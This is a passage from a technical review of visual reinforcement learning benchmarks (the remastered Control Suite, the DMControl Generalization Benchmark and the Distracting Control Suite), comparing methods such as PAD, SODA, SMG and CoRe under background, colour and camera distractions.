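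In these tasks, the augmentations also restored nearly all of the return under new floors. On Ball in Cup Catch, the crop-only agent lost 84.2% of its return when the floor changed, while the agent with network randomization lost 1.7%. The spread supports the idea that the augmentations work by making the encoder's output steadier, but this is a correlation in two tasks, and Grigsby and Qi present the explanation as speculation. They also trained the encoders with the penalty described above, which directly encourages similar outputs for original and augmented images.

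A small spread does not guarantee a good policy. An encoder that gave the same output for every state would have zero spread and be useless for control, so the spread should be compared with how much the output changes when the robot moves. *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives an upper bound on the gap between training and test performance. The bound depends on how far the representation shifts between the training and test scenes and on the policy's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much its actions can change for a given change in its input. If the policy reacts sharply to small differences, even a modest spread in the encoder's output can ruin its behaviour.

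For their other diagnostic, Grigsby and Qi mapped the encoder's activity by averaging a convolutional layer's activations over its channels, resizing the result and laying it over the input image. With the default checkerboard floor in Ball in Cup Catch, activity in both the crop-only and jitter-trained encoders was concentrated on the path of the ball and the nearest edge of the cup. When the floor changed to concrete, the crop-only encoder also responded strongly to other parts of the image, while the jitter-trained encoder's activity stayed in the same places.

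The map shows that the disturbance already appears in the convolutional layers, before the image is reduced to 50 numbers. But it covers only one task and one change of floor, and a bright region on such a map does not necessarily affect the agent's action.

The two diagnostics also cannot distinguish an agent that used the checkerboard as a clue during training from one that had never seen concrete, because the spread and the activity map would look much the same in both cases.

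### Who uses the suite now

The remastered suite is still used, but mostly for a purpose other than the zero-shot test. In *Pre-training Contextualized World Models with In-the-wild Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023) asked whether a world model can learn something useful from ordinary internet videos before it controls a robot. Their model handles appearance and movement separately. A context encoder takes one randomly chosen frame and passes its textures and colours to the part of the model that reconstructs images, so the part that predicts movement does not have to store them. They then fine-tuned the model on control tasks, including some from the remastered suite.

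The suite suits this design because its scenery stays fixed throughout an episode, and the method assumes that context doesn't change. A video background would break that assumption, since one frame can't describe a changing scene.

Two papers from July 2026, by overlapping groups at Beijing Jiaotong University, adopted the same test. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Local Motion Matters*, pre-train on videos by following the movement of small patches around tracked points. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Temporal Correlations*, train an encoder to separate the parts of a video by how quickly they change. Both papers use three of the 24 tasks, Walker Run, Hopper Stand and Cheetah Run, and report faster learning than with earlier video pre-training methods.

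These agents train with the distractions present. In *Local Motion Matters*, the environment resamples seven visual factors each episode. This resembles the many-scene training that Grigsby and Qi abandoned, so the suite now measures how quickly a pre-trained agent learns in varied scenes. The learning curves cannot be compared with the returns of 25 to 28 on Walker Walk, which came from agents that had seen only one scene.

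Zero-shot studies have largely used other benchmarks. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) listed the remastered suite alongside three other variants of the Control Suite. Both the 2022 survey of augmentation and the 2024 study of the generalization gap used one of those variants, the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, which *Normalization Enhances Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) called well established. *VIGOR* (2026), a zero-shot method published in October, tests six Control Suite tasks under seven kinds of distraction at two levels of difficulty. It changes colours, lights, backgrounds and cameras, much as Grigsby and Qi did, but takes its protocol from later work by Yuan and colleagues.

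## The DMControl Generalization Benchmark: random colours and video backgrounds at test time

The DMControl Generalization Benchmark tests zero-shot generalization, like the remastered suite, but with fewer kinds of change. An agent trains in the default scene of a Control Suite task, then is tested with new colours or a video playing behind the body, while the camera setup stays the same. Hansen and Wang (2020) released the benchmark in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, together with SODA, a training method that did well on it. The tests come from a slightly older paper about a different problem.

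### The tests in the PAD paper

Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation During Deployment*, asked whether an agent can keep learning in a new place where nobody supplies a reward. Their method, PAD, uses something the agent always knows, which is the action it has just taken. An extra network p reads the encoder's outputs for two successive observations and predicts the action between them, with the loss

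L = ‖a_t − p(e(o_t), e(o_{t+1}))‖²

During training, this loss runs alongside SAC. At test time SAC stops, but the loss keeps updating the encoder e, with one gradient step per episode step. The layers that choose the action stay frozen. PAD is not strictly zero-shot, because its encoder learns from the test images.

"Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment" tests its method on a real robot arm and on three altered versions of the Control Suite tasks. The first version recolours the body, the foreground and the background from a fixed set of 100 colours. The second plays natural videos behind the body. The third adds coloured shapes that the body cannot touch, both in front of it and behind it. The paper averages each Control Suite score over ten training runs and 100 starting positions.

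They also trained a blind agent, which receives only its own previous actions. The table compares it with SAC trained on randomly cropped images.

| Task | Blind agent, clean | SAC, clean | SAC, random colours | SAC, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 235 | 847 | 414 | 616 |
| Walker Stand | 388 | 959 | 719 | 899 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 132 | 850 | 592 | 375 |
| Ball in Cup Catch | 150 | 725 | 411 | 393 |
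| Finger Spin | 3 | 809 | 626 | 447 |
| Cheetah Run | 264 | 387 | 154 | 194 |

On most of these tasks the agent needs its camera, which addresses much of the concern about open-loop policies from the 2018 experiments. The exception is Cheetah Run, where an agent without camera input earned about two thirds as much reward as one with it. When the scenery changed, the agent with camera input did worse than the one without, because its policy kept acting on the encoder's output, which was now wrong.

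Adaptation helped modestly. On Walker Walk with random colours, SAC scored 414, SAC trained with the action-prediction loss scored 406, and the same agent with adaptation scored 468. The agent needed about ten episodes of practice with rewards in the new scene to beat that, reaching 489. With video backgrounds, SAC, SAC with the extra loss, and the adapting agent scored 616, 694 and 717, so most of the gain came from the extra loss during training.

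The effect of the coloured shapes varied by task. SAC still scored 815 on Cartpole Swingup, but its score on Ball in Cup Catch fell from 725 to 177, close to the blind agent's 150. PAD scored 545 on that task.

### Four test sets, and one agent in all of them

Hansen and Wang dropped the shapes and made an easy and a hard version of the other two changes:

- color_easy and color_hard give the background, the floor and the body random colours, with larger changes in the hard version.
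- video_easy plays a video on the skybox only, so the floor stays as it was in training.
- video_hard replaces the whole background with video. The floor disappears, and with it the shadow that the body casts.

PAD's scores on color_hard and video_easy are the same as the random-colour and video scores in Hansen and colleagues' paper, so these two sets appear to be the original tests under new names.

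The main experiments cover five tasks: Walker Walk, Walker Stand, Cartpole Swingup, Ball in Cup Catch and Finger Spin. Every agent trains for 500,000 steps in the clean environment. The published scores are means over five training runs.

RAD, which is SAC with random crops, scored very differently on the four test sets. On Walker Walk it scored 636 on color_easy, 400 on color_hard, 606 on video_easy and 56 on video_hard. Hansen and Wang show the clean scores only as curves, but the nearly identical agent in the PAD paper scored 847 in the clean scene. Relative to that score, RAD lost about 25%, 53%, 28% and 93% respectively. A video on the skybox therefore lowered the score about as much as a mild change of colours, while the same sort of video with the floor removed lowered it almost to zero.

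The older methods did no better on video_hard. CURL scored 58 and PAD 93 on Walker Walk, against 235 for the blind agent in the clean scene. Both also scored below the blind agent on Walker Stand, Cartpole Swingup and Ball in Cup Catch. They beat it only on Finger Spin, where CURL scored 27, PAD scored 56 and a blind agent scores almost nothing.

### Why losing the floor does so much damage

Hansen and Wang attribute the gap to observational overfitting. They report that their baseline agents tended to rely on features such as shadows, which may correlate with reward in training but need not be present at test time. A walker's shadow moves with its legs, so an encoder can learn to infer the gait partly from the shadow, and training in a single scene does not discourage this. The shadow resembles the scoreboard timer in the Sonic example, except that it shows the body itself rather than only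 correlating with progress.

Results on the remastered suite also support this, since changing only the floor reduced the return of SAC with crops by 97% on Walker Walk. But Hansen and Wang did not remove the shadow and the floor separately, so the share of the loss due to shadows is unknown.

The missing floor might also make the task itself harder, because the sliding floor pattern is the most direct sign of forward speed. Without it, the agent has to infer its speed from how its legs move. This is possible, since a 2024 method scores 814 on Walker Walk in video_hard. The benchmark therefore still meets the condition that the image must contain the state, and lost information can explain only a small part of RAD's fall to 56.

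Scores may also drop on video_hard because more of the picture is new. Everything around the body is unfamiliar and moving, so more of the encoder's input differs from its training images. That would lower scores even for an agent that never relied on the floor. RAD's score on Cartpole Swingup fell from 373 on video_easy to 110 on video_hard, although the cart does not run on the floor and the task does not require a ground pattern.

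### SODA: strong augmentation kept away from the policy

SODA, short for soft data augmentation, answers a practical problem. Strong augmentations such as random convolution show the agent more variety, but training SAC directly on heavily altered images makes learning slow and unstable. Hansen and Wang split the work in two. The policy learns only from ordinary cropped images, and the encoder separately learns to treat an altered image like the original. One round goes as follows:

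1. SAC draws a batch of stored experience and updates the actor, the critic and the encoder on the cropped images. It does this twice.
2. The algorithm draws another batch of observations o and makes a strongly altered copy o′ of each.
3. The encoder and two small extra networks turn o′ into a list of 100 numbers, ẑ.
4. A slow copy of the encoder and of the first extra network turns the unaltered o into 100 target numbers, z*.
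5. The algorithm scales both lists to length 1 and takes a gradient step that reduces the squared distance between them, ‖ẑ/‖ẑ‖ − z*/‖z*‖‖².
6. The slow copy moves 0.5% of the way towards the current networks.

The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2cos(angle between them), so only their directions matter. At test time the agent uses only its encoder and actor, without the extra networks or the slow copy.

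An encoder that gave the same output for every image would also bring this loss to zero. Hansen and Wang explain that this does not happen because the targets keep shifting as the slow copy changes, which makes constant output unstable, and because SAC trains the same encoder and cannot obtain reward without information about the body.

Grigsby and Qi had the same goal for their penalty on the remastered suite, but they also trained their policy on the altered images. Hansen and Wang tested which losses should use the altered images, applying random convolution on Walker Walk and Walker Stand. Altering the images only for the extra loss worked best, and altering them for both SAC and the extra loss worked better than altering them for SAC alone.

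### Random overlay

The second ingredient is an augmentation that Hansen and Wang introduced in the same paper. Random overlay blends the camera image o with an unrelated photograph ε:

t(o) = (1 − α)·o + α·ε

They set α to 0.5, an equal blend, and drew the photographs from Places, a dataset of 1.8 million scene images. A pixel of brightness 200 blended with a photograph pixel of brightness 100 becomes 150. The walker looks half transparent, with a kitchen or a hillside showing through its body as well as around it.

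SODA with random overlay produced these scores:

| Task | color_easy | color_hard | video_easy | video_hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 811 | 692 | 768 | 381 |
| Walker Stand | 960 | 893 | 955 | 771 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 859 | 805 | 758 | 429 |
| Ball in Cup Catch | 969 | 949 | 875 | 327 |
| Finger Spin | 855 | 793 | 695 | 302 |
| Mean | 891 | 826 | 810 | 442 |

Across five tasks on color_hard and video_easy, SODA beat CURL, RAD and PAD in nine of ten cases. The largest gain was on Ball in Cup Catch with video_easy, where SODA scored 875 and RAD 481. Some of the wins were too small to be meaningful. On Finger Spin with video_easy, for example, SODA scored 695 and PAD 691, with standard deviations of 97 and 80. On video_hard, SODA was the first method to score clearly above the blind agent on all five tasks, though it lost more than half of its color_easy return on every task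 except Walker Stand.

### Pushing a cube with a simulated arm

Hansen and Wang wanted a test closer to practical use, so they also trained a simulated robot arm to push a yellow cube onto a red disc. An episode lasts 50 steps. The reward at each step is 1 if the cube is on the disc, minus a small penalty for its distance from the disc, so a return of 25 means the cube was in place for more than half the episode. At test time they changed the colours or the background and also varied the camera, lighting and textures.

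| Scene | SAC | SAC with overlay | SODA with convolution | SODA with overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 14.5 | 15.8 | 14.4 | 21.3 |
| Random colours | 7.2 | 13.5 | 1.4 | 18.0 |
| Video background | 0.9 | 7.6 | −4.5 | 13.9 |

With overlay, SODA was the best method in all three scenes. It lost about a third of its return under video, while plain SAC lost nearly all of its return. With random convolution, SODA did worse than plain SAC in both altered scenes. The SODA paper's claim that its method outperforms the baselines here therefore holds only with overlay.

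### Does the benchmark measure matched augmentation?

The pushing results suggest that the choice of augmentation matters a great deal. Random overlay blends natural photographs into the encoder's training images, and the video sets test it with natural videos. Ha, Kim and Kim (2025) took the test videos for *Dream to Generalize* from RealEstate10K, a collection of property videos, and Kinetics-400. An agent trained on observations blended with hundreds of thousands of photographs of rooms and landscapes may score well because the test resembles its training data.

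The scores on video_easy, averaged over the five tasks, fit this objection well:

| Augmentation | Trained with SAC alone | Trained with SODA |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 521 (RAD) | – |
| Random convolution | 277 | 583 |
| Random overlay | 743 | 810 |

Changing SODA's augmentation from convolution to overlay added 227 points, while replacing plain SAC with SODA, using overlay for both, added 67. Plain SAC with overlay also beat SODA with convolution by a wide margin. SODA helps a lot with random convolution, which ruins the performance of plain SAC. But most of SODA's lead over RAD on videos comes from the photographs that overlay blends into the observations.

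Hansen and Wang attribute the difference to random convolution covering less variation in features such as textures and local colours. In *Learning Robust Representations via Bidirectional Transition for Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2023) report that their method also gained more from overlay than from convolution. They attribute this to overlay producing textures that better match the video background.

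In the PAD experiments, Hansen and colleagues trained SAC on 100 random colour schemes, drawn from the same distribution as the colour test but with less variance, because training on the full range did not converge. On videos, these agents scored below plain SAC on five of eight tasks, and the researchers suggest that random colours do not cover the image statistics of video. Even on the colour test, the agents beat plain SAC on only four of nine tasks. Training on similar scenes therefore does not guarantee a good score, since the agent also has to learn the task while the colours keep changing. SODA avoids part of that difficulty by training the policy on unaltered images.

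The best evidence against the objection is SODA's score with overlay on random colours. A flat orange floor looks nothing like a photograph blended into the picture, yet the agent averaged 826 on color_hard, where RAD averaged 568. That is slightly more than SODA's own 810 on video_easy. Hansen and Wang stress this result and conclude that SODA benefits from strong and varied augmentation. If overlay only taught an agent to cope with photographs, the colour scores should have stayed near RAD's.

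This rules out the narrowest form of the objection but not a broader one, because an overlay also changes colours. Blending a yellow leg with a blue sky turns the leg greyish, and over many photographs the body and floor take on many different tints. The colour test may lie within the range of images that overlay produces, even though no single blended image resembles it.

The video_hard scores help decide between these readings. That set also consists of natural video, but SODA's mean drops from 810 to 442. A blend at α = 0.5 keeps the original floor and shadow at half strength in every training image, so the encoder can keep using them, but video_hard removes them. If the agent had learned to ignore everything except the body, its score would have dropped very little. SODA seems to be robust to roughly the range of changes its augmentation covers, which is broad but doesn't include removing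 the floor and shadow.

Random overlay is still sensible when a designer knows that a robot will face cluttered rooms and can train it with pictures of them. But the benchmark is meant to represent changes nobody anticipated, so a fair comparison between two algorithms gives both the same augmentation.

### How far the scores have risen

Later papers report much higher scores, with the largest gains on video_hard. Comparing the scores takes care because the papers use different tasks and give their agents different help in training. The table shows video_hard returns on three tasks, next to the blind agent's return in the clean scene.

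| Agent | Walker Walk | Cartpole Swingup | Cheetah Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind agent (clean scene) | 235 | 132 | 264 |
| RAD | 56 | 110 | – |
| PAD | 93 | 123 | 17 |
| SODA | 381 | 429 | 145 |
| Dr. G | 782 | 545 | 489 |
| SMG | 814 | 764 | 303 |

The PAD and SODA figures for Cheetah Run come from Ha and colleagues, as the original benchmark experiments left that task out.

**Dr. G**, by Ha and colleagues, is a version of Dreamer that learns its world model without reconstructing images. Its encoder learns to match a slightly shifted copy of an image with a copy that has a random overlay. The world model learns to predict the encodings of overlaid images, and also has to infer which action led from one predicted state to the next. The agents trained for 500,000 environment steps, with three runs per task. The paper went online in June 2025 but carries a 2023 conference copyright, so its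 results are probably older than SMG's.

Over six tasks, Dr. G's returns average 560 on video_easy and 509 on video_hard, so removing the floor reduced them only a little. These means are lower than some others in this section mainly because the six tasks include Hopper Hop, where Dr. G scores below 200. Ha and colleagues claim an average improvement of 117% over earlier methods, but that average leaves out the two of twelve cases that Dr. G lost. SODA beat it in both, on the video_easy versions of Ball in Cup Catch (875 against 701) and Cartpole Swingup (758 against 572).

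On Cheetah Run, Dr. G scored 489 with the floor removed, more than the 387 that plain SAC scored in the clean scene. A good part of its lead must therefore come from learning to run better. Test returns depend on both how well an agent runs and how well it copes with visual changes, and separating the two requires the same agent's score in the clean scene.

**SMG** comes from Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Focus On What Matters*. It uses two encoders, one for the parts of the image that matter to the task and one for the rest, and predicts a mask M that marks which pixels belong to which. The two halves together have to reconstruct the camera image. A penalty keeps the masked area near a preset share of the picture, because otherwise the mask spreads over everything. SMG then uses its own mask to make new training images, in which a random picture ε replaces all that lies outside the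 body:

t(o) = o·M + ε·(1 − M)

This augmentation is meant to simulate the video-background setting. Unlike random overlay, it removes the floor and the shadow completely, as video_hard does. The agents train with a random mix of the two augmentations, and additional losses encourage the mask and the critic's estimates to stay the same on altered images.

SMG averages 801 on video_easy and 749 on video_hard over five tasks, with four runs each. It uses Cheetah Run in place of Ball in Cup Catch, so these means are not directly comparable with SODA's. On the four tasks that both papers used, SMG averages 914 on video_easy against 794 for SODA, and 861 against 471 on video_hard. SMG's lead over SODA is about three times as large on video_hard, the set that its augmentation most closely resembles.

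SMG's lead looks even larger in the SMG paper, because Zhang, Lv and colleagues reran the older methods with a smaller batch size. On Walker Stand in video_hard, their rerun of SODA scored 406, compared with the 771 that Hansen and Wang had reported.

Matched images alone do not explain SMG's result, though. Removing the loss that keeps the critic's estimates steady reduced the video_hard return by 56% on average, compared with 23% and 30% for removing each of the two losses that shape the mask. The agent also has to find the body from one clean scene, without any labels.

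**ACO-MoE** has the highest scores of the methods here. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, first posted in April 2026 and since revised) reports means of 797 on video_hard and 806 on color_hard over five tasks. It lists SMG at 749 and 697. The 749 equals the mean of the five tasks in SMG's paper, so both papers probably use the same tasks. FTR, which picks out objects with a segmentation model and keeps adapting at test time, reaches 762 on video_hard.

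ACO-MoE, however, trains quite differently. It places a repair network in front of the controller to clean each frame. The network learns from pairs of clean and altered frames, and some of the altered frames contain the benchmark's own kinds of distraction. It also receives masks of the body, which a large segmentation model drew on the clean frames using prompts written by a vision-language model. The controllers then train for one million environment steps on images processed by the mask predictor. ACO-MoE was also tried on a real robot arm.

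RAD, SODA and SMG were trained with only the clean scene and generic pictures. ACO-MoE's controller is also trained without distractions, but its repair network is trained with them, so the score of 797 shows how well a system can remove a kind of distraction it was trained on. Fang and colleagues report that on video_hard, the system lost 57% of its return when it repaired the colours but did not separate the body from the background, and about 11% when it separated the body but did not repair the colours.

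## The Distracting Control Suite: background, colour and camera changes in measured amounts

Stone and colleagues at Google built the Distracting Control Suite so that researchers could increase a distraction gradually and see where an agent starts to fail. This is hard to do with the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, which offers an easy and a hard version of its changes, or with the remastered suite, which turns each kind of change on or off. The Distracting Control Suite changes the camera position, the colours of objects and the background. Each change has its own difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and can be static or dynamic, and researchers can combine the changes in any way. As in the remastered suite, the program alters the scene before the simulator renders it and leaves the physics unchanged.

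The suite covers six tasks: Ball in Cup Catch, Cartpole Swingup, Cheetah Run, Finger Spin, Walker Walk and Reacher Easy. In Reacher Easy, a two-part arm has to reach a target.

### The three scales

Four numbers set the camera's position. They are an angle around the body, an angle above it, a distance r, and a roll, which tilts the whole picture like a crooked painting. If β is the difficulty and r₀ the original distance, the limits are

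largest angle (around, above and roll) = πβ/2

r₀(1 − 0.5β) ≤ r ≤ r₀(1 + 1.5β)

At full difficulty the camera can swing through a quarter circle, and its distance can range from half to two and a half times the original. It always points at the body or, in tasks with a fixed camera, at the place where the body started.

In the static setting the program draws one camera position per episode. In the dynamic setting the camera takes a random walk. Each step adds a random number with spread σ to the camera's velocity v, and the velocity then moves the position c:

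v_n = v_{n−1} + N(0, σ)

c_n = c_{n−1} + v_n

Because the randomness acts on the velocity, the camera moves smoothly instead of shaking. Both σ and the speed limit grow in proportion to β. For example, the roll changes by at most πβ/50 per step, so at any difficulty the camera needs at least 25 steps to tilt from level to its limit.

Colours work channel by channel, for red, green and blue. If x is the original brightness of a channel, the program starts each episode with a value x₀ drawn evenly from between x − β and x + β. In the dynamic setting the colour then drifts:

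x_n = x_{n−1} + N(0, 0.03β)

The program clips the result to within β of the original. Over a 1,000-step episode, a random walk with steps of 0.03β typically covers about 0.03β × √1000, or 0.95β. The body's colour therefore barely changes from one frame to the next but can drift across most of its permitted range by the end.

The backgrounds come from DAVIS 2017, a set of short clips made for research on tracking objects in video, and are projected onto the skybox. At the start of each episode, the program picks a random clip and a random frame from it. A static background stays on that frame, while a dynamic one plays to the end of the clip, then backwards, then forwards again, so that the agent never sees a cut. The number of clips in use, from 0 to 60, usually sets the difficulty.

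In many tasks the floor would hide the video, so Stone and colleagues made it partly or wholly transparent. Its opacity is 0 for Reacher and 0.3 for the ball and cup, the cart and the finger. It stays at 1 for the walker and the cheetah, because the floor matters to those tasks and takes up little of the picture. By contrast, video_hard removes the floor.

The suite's presets give a sense of scale:

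| Preset | β | Camera angles up to | Camera distance | Colour shift per channel | Clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.1 | 9° | 0.95 to 1.15 times the original | 0.1 | 4 |
| Medium | 0.2 | 18° | 0.90 to 1.30 times | 0.2 | 8 |
| Hard | 0.3 | 27° | 0.85 to 1.45 times | 0.3 | no limit |

The paper reports results only for the easy and medium presets. The hard preset appears in the code released by Google Research, and some later papers use it.

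At easy and medium, the picture still contains nearly everything the agent needs. Moving the camera 9° to one side of the walker makes its stride look 1% shorter, and 18° makes it look about 5% shorter. Near the top of the scale, the picture loses much of this information. From 90° to the side, the camera looks along the plane in which the walker moves, and one leg hides the other. A low return at a camera difficulty of 1 is therefore much weaker evidence of poor perception than a low return at 0.1.

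### Agents that trained in the clean scene

The experiments compare SAC with QT-Opt, which has a critic but no actor. To choose an action, QT-Opt scores many random candidates with the critic, keeps the best ones and searches again near them. Stone and colleagues ran both algorithms without augmentation, with random crops (RAD) and with DrQ's averaging over two crops. Each agent trained for 500,000 environment steps, with five runs per task. In the clean environment, the four versions with crops performed about equally well, averaging between 801 and 836 over the six tasks.

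In the first experiment, agents trained in the clean environment and then met one kind of distraction at a time, at increasing difficulty. The best methods lost half their score at these points:

- colour: 0.6
- camera: 0.2
- background: below 0.1

This test used all 60 clips, and the background scale set how strongly the video showed through the original backdrop. At a weight of 0.1, a backdrop pixel of brightness 100 blended with a video pixel of brightness 200 becomes 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 200 = 110, which a person would see as a faint tint. The body is as visible as before, so the agents must have failed because their encoders reacted strongly to slightly unfamiliar pixels.

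The difficulty scales aren't comparable, so a camera difficulty of 0.2 is not the same amount of distraction as a colour difficulty of 0.2. But a colour difficulty of 0.6 lets each channel shift by more than half its range, so the agents did tolerate large colour changes. SAC coped better with new colours than QT-Opt did.

Whether the distractions moved during an episode made no visible difference. This is a little surprising, since a moving background adds false motion to the stacked frames. Perhaps an agent that has only seen one background fails as soon as the image looks unfamiliar, so movement does little further harm.

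### Agents that trained with distractions

The second experiment also applied the distractions during training, still one kind at a time, and the video now covered the whole backdrop. Training with distractions improved scores a lot for backgrounds and somewhat for cameras. It hardly helped for colours, although the agents had far more opportunity to get used to new colours than in the first experiment.

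Moving backgrounds gave better results than still ones. QT-Opt with crops kept 87% of its clean score when trained with four playing videos and 60% when trained with still frames from them. This fits the earlier point that the agent sees more variety per episode when the distraction moves.

Stone and colleagues write that moving cameras also gave higher scores than fixed ones, but their results at the two lower difficulties show the opposite. At 0.1, QT-Opt with crops kept 88% of its score with a displaced but fixed camera and 80% with a drifting one. At 0.2 it kept 57% and 52%, and the other three methods with crops also kept less with a drifting camera. The claim may hold at higher difficulties, but a drifting camera is harder at the difficulties the benchmark uses.

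As agents trained on more videos, their scores on those videos fell, while their scores on unseen videos rose at first and then levelled off at about a dozen training videos. Results from a later paper suggest that the algorithms caused this plateau, and that agents can learn more from additional videos.

Srivastava, Talbott and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Robotic Control from Pixels using Contrastive Recurrent State-Space Models*, trained three methods with DAVIS videos playing in the background as the only distraction, then tested them on unseen clips. Only their own method, CoRe, scored higher after training on 60 clips than after training on two, with its average over the six tasks rising from 665 to 855. PSE, which groups images that call for similar future actions, fell from 734 to 719, and CURL fell from 593 to 525.

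### All distractions at once

The third experiment combines all three distractions and is the actual benchmark. These are the returns averaged over the six tasks:

| Method | Clean | Easy, static | Easy, dynamic | Medium, static | Medium, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 265 | 94 | 98 | 76 | 86 |
| SAC with RAD | 836 | 182 | 270 | 113 | 89 |
| SAC with DrQ | 808 | 166 | 199 | 126 | 89 |
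| QT-Opt | 372 | 149 | 118 | 109 | 87 |
| QT-Opt with RAD | 820 | 317 | 343 | 165 | 103 |
| QT-Opt with DrQ | 801 | 299 | 265 | 170 | 102 |

The easy preset uses four background videos and limits camera angles to 9° and colour shifts to a tenth of the range. Even so, the best method lost more than half of its clean score. The drop was largest on Walker Walk, where QT-Opt with RAD scored 648 in the clean environment, 109 on easy dynamic and 64 on medium dynamic.

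Distractors also changed the ranking of methods. SAC and QT-Opt with crops were level in the clean environment, but in the easy static setting QT-Opt with RAD scored 317 and SAC with RAD scored 182, even though earlier researchers had tuned SAC with DrQ on these tasks from pixels and had tuned QT-Opt only with state measurements. Stone and colleagues conclude that results from simple environments may not carry over to more realistic ones. But the ranking also depends on the protocol, since SAC was more robust than QT-Opt when agents trained in the clean environment and were then tested with new colours.

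### Why the losses compound

If each distraction took away its share of the score independently of the others, the shares that remain would multiply. Stone and colleagues checked this by comparing the product of the three separate shares with the share that was left when all three distractions were on. The figures for QT-Opt with RAD are:

| Setting | Camera | Colour | Background | Product | Measured together |
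|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, static | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Easy, dynamic | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Medium, static | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Medium, dynamic | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.13 |

In the easy dynamic setting, the agent kept 80% of its score with the moving camera alone, 97% with the changing colours alone and 87% with the videos alone. Multiplying these shares predicts that with all three distractions together it would keep about 68% of its clean score of 820, or about 555. It scored 343, or 42%. The measured share was below the product for all four methods with crops, in all four settings, and the gap was larger when the distractions moved.

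One explanation is that the distractions interfere with each other in the image. When only the camera drifts, everything in the scene shifts in the same way, and an encoder could learn to ignore that shift. When a video also plays, the differences between frames combine the motion of the camera, the video and the body. A colour shift can also bring the body's colour closer to the colours in the video. The larger gap in the dynamic setting is consistent with this explanation.

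The gap could also arise without any interference, because return does not fall in proportion to errors in perception. A walker can misjudge its leg angles slightly and still walk, but beyond some point it falls over and earns little for the rest of the episode. Three errors that are harmless one at a time can together push it past that point. Alternatively, the combination may slow learning, so that an agent is further from fully trained when its fixed budget of 500,000 steps runs out. Stone and colleagues did not test pairs of distractions or longer training, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

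Whatever the cause, testing one factor at a time makes agents look more robust than they are. Judged only by the shares of 80%, 97% and 87%, this agent would seem fairly robust. For the same reason, the small loss under new lighting on the remastered version of Walker Walk probably understates how much a lighting change lowers performance when other things change too.

### When the score is close to a blind agent's

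Stone and colleagues turned the camera to face backwards in the medium setting to measure how much reward an agent can get without seeing the task. They plot these blind scores as bars, without a table, but write that in the medium dynamic setting current methods "only barely outperform the blind baseline".

So a return of 103 in the medium dynamic setting is hardly evidence that an agent is using the images. The six methods have clean scores from 265 to 836, but all of them score between 86 and 103 in this setting, and their order within that range means very little. In 2021 the setting could be used to show that none of the methods worked, but not which was closest to working.

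Shares of the clean score also become misleading when scores under distraction are very low. SAC without crops kept 86 of 265 points, or 32%, while SAC with RAD kept 89 of 836, or 11%. By that measure the weaker agent looks three times as robust, although both probably did little better than an agent that could not see. The same problem affects the compounding figures for medium dynamic, where the measured share of 0.13 may be close to the lowest possible value. If so, the true interaction is even stronger than the table shows.

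A stronger blind agent in the PAD experiments, which knew its own previous actions, scored 264 on Cheetah Run and 235 on Walker Walk. In the medium dynamic setting, the best scores on those tasks were 71 and 112. The training set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the distracting images hindered learning and that the agents could have scored higher by ignoring their cameras.

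### CoRe: a model with memory

Agents can still learn in the medium setting. In the paper that introduced CoRe, Srivastava and colleagues at Apple trained agents in the medium dynamic setting, where CoRe averaged 480 after 500,000 environment steps and 684 after a million, over ten runs per task. The images must therefore contain enough information to do the tasks reasonably well. The improvement with more steps also shows that low scores at 500,000 steps are partly due to slow learning.

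CoRe has a recurrent network, which carries a memory from frame to frame. From this memory and the latest action it predicts the encoding of the next image, and training rewards it when the prediction matches the real next image better than it matches other images in the batch. SAC then learns its policy on top of the memory. Srivastava and colleagues removed or swapped parts of the method to see which mattered. All the scores below are for medium dynamic after 500,000 steps:

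| Variant | Memory | Picks out the right image | Predicts the next state | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURL | no | yes | no | 223 |
| SAC with memory | yes | no | no | 198 |
| SAC with memory and prediction | yes | no | yes | 244 |
| CURL with memory | yes | yes | no | 232 |
| CoRe, reconstructing images | yes | no | yes | 147 |
| CoRe | yes | yes | yes | 480 |

No single ingredient is enough, and any two together reach about half of CoRe's score. Reconstruction did worst, as one would expect if the model uses its capacity to reproduce the videos.

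The paper's explanation for the role of memory is that a recurrent network's internal state changes gradually, so its predictions for neighbouring moments are similar and training has to separate the right image from close alternatives. Images a few frames apart share nearly the same background and camera angle, so the model has to look for other differences, such as the position of the legs. This may also be relevant to the conflicting results for contrastive methods with driving videos, where a contrastive method without such a memory did poorly in 2020.

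Results on the easy dynamic setting have continued to improve. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* reports scores of 701 for its method, VIBES, and 586 for CoRe after 500,000 steps, both on held-out videos.

### DIQL: two pictures of every moment

*Domain invariant Q-learning for model-free robust continuous control under visual distractions* (Dupuis, Rabarisoa and colleagues, 2022) presents DIQL, a method that renders the same physical state twice at every step, once clean and once with distractions. This requires a simulator. Because both images show the same state, the critic should give them the same value.

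The critic's error depends on the current observation and the next one, so with two versions of each there are four ways to pair them. If L_ij is the critic's squared error when it sees version i now and version j next, DIQL minimises

L₁₁ + L₂₂ + L₁₂ + L₂₁ + λ · Var(L₁₁, L₁₂, L₂₁, L₂₂)

The mixed terms L₁₂ and L₂₁ link the two versions. The variance term, weighted by λ, penalises a critic that does well on one version and badly on the other.

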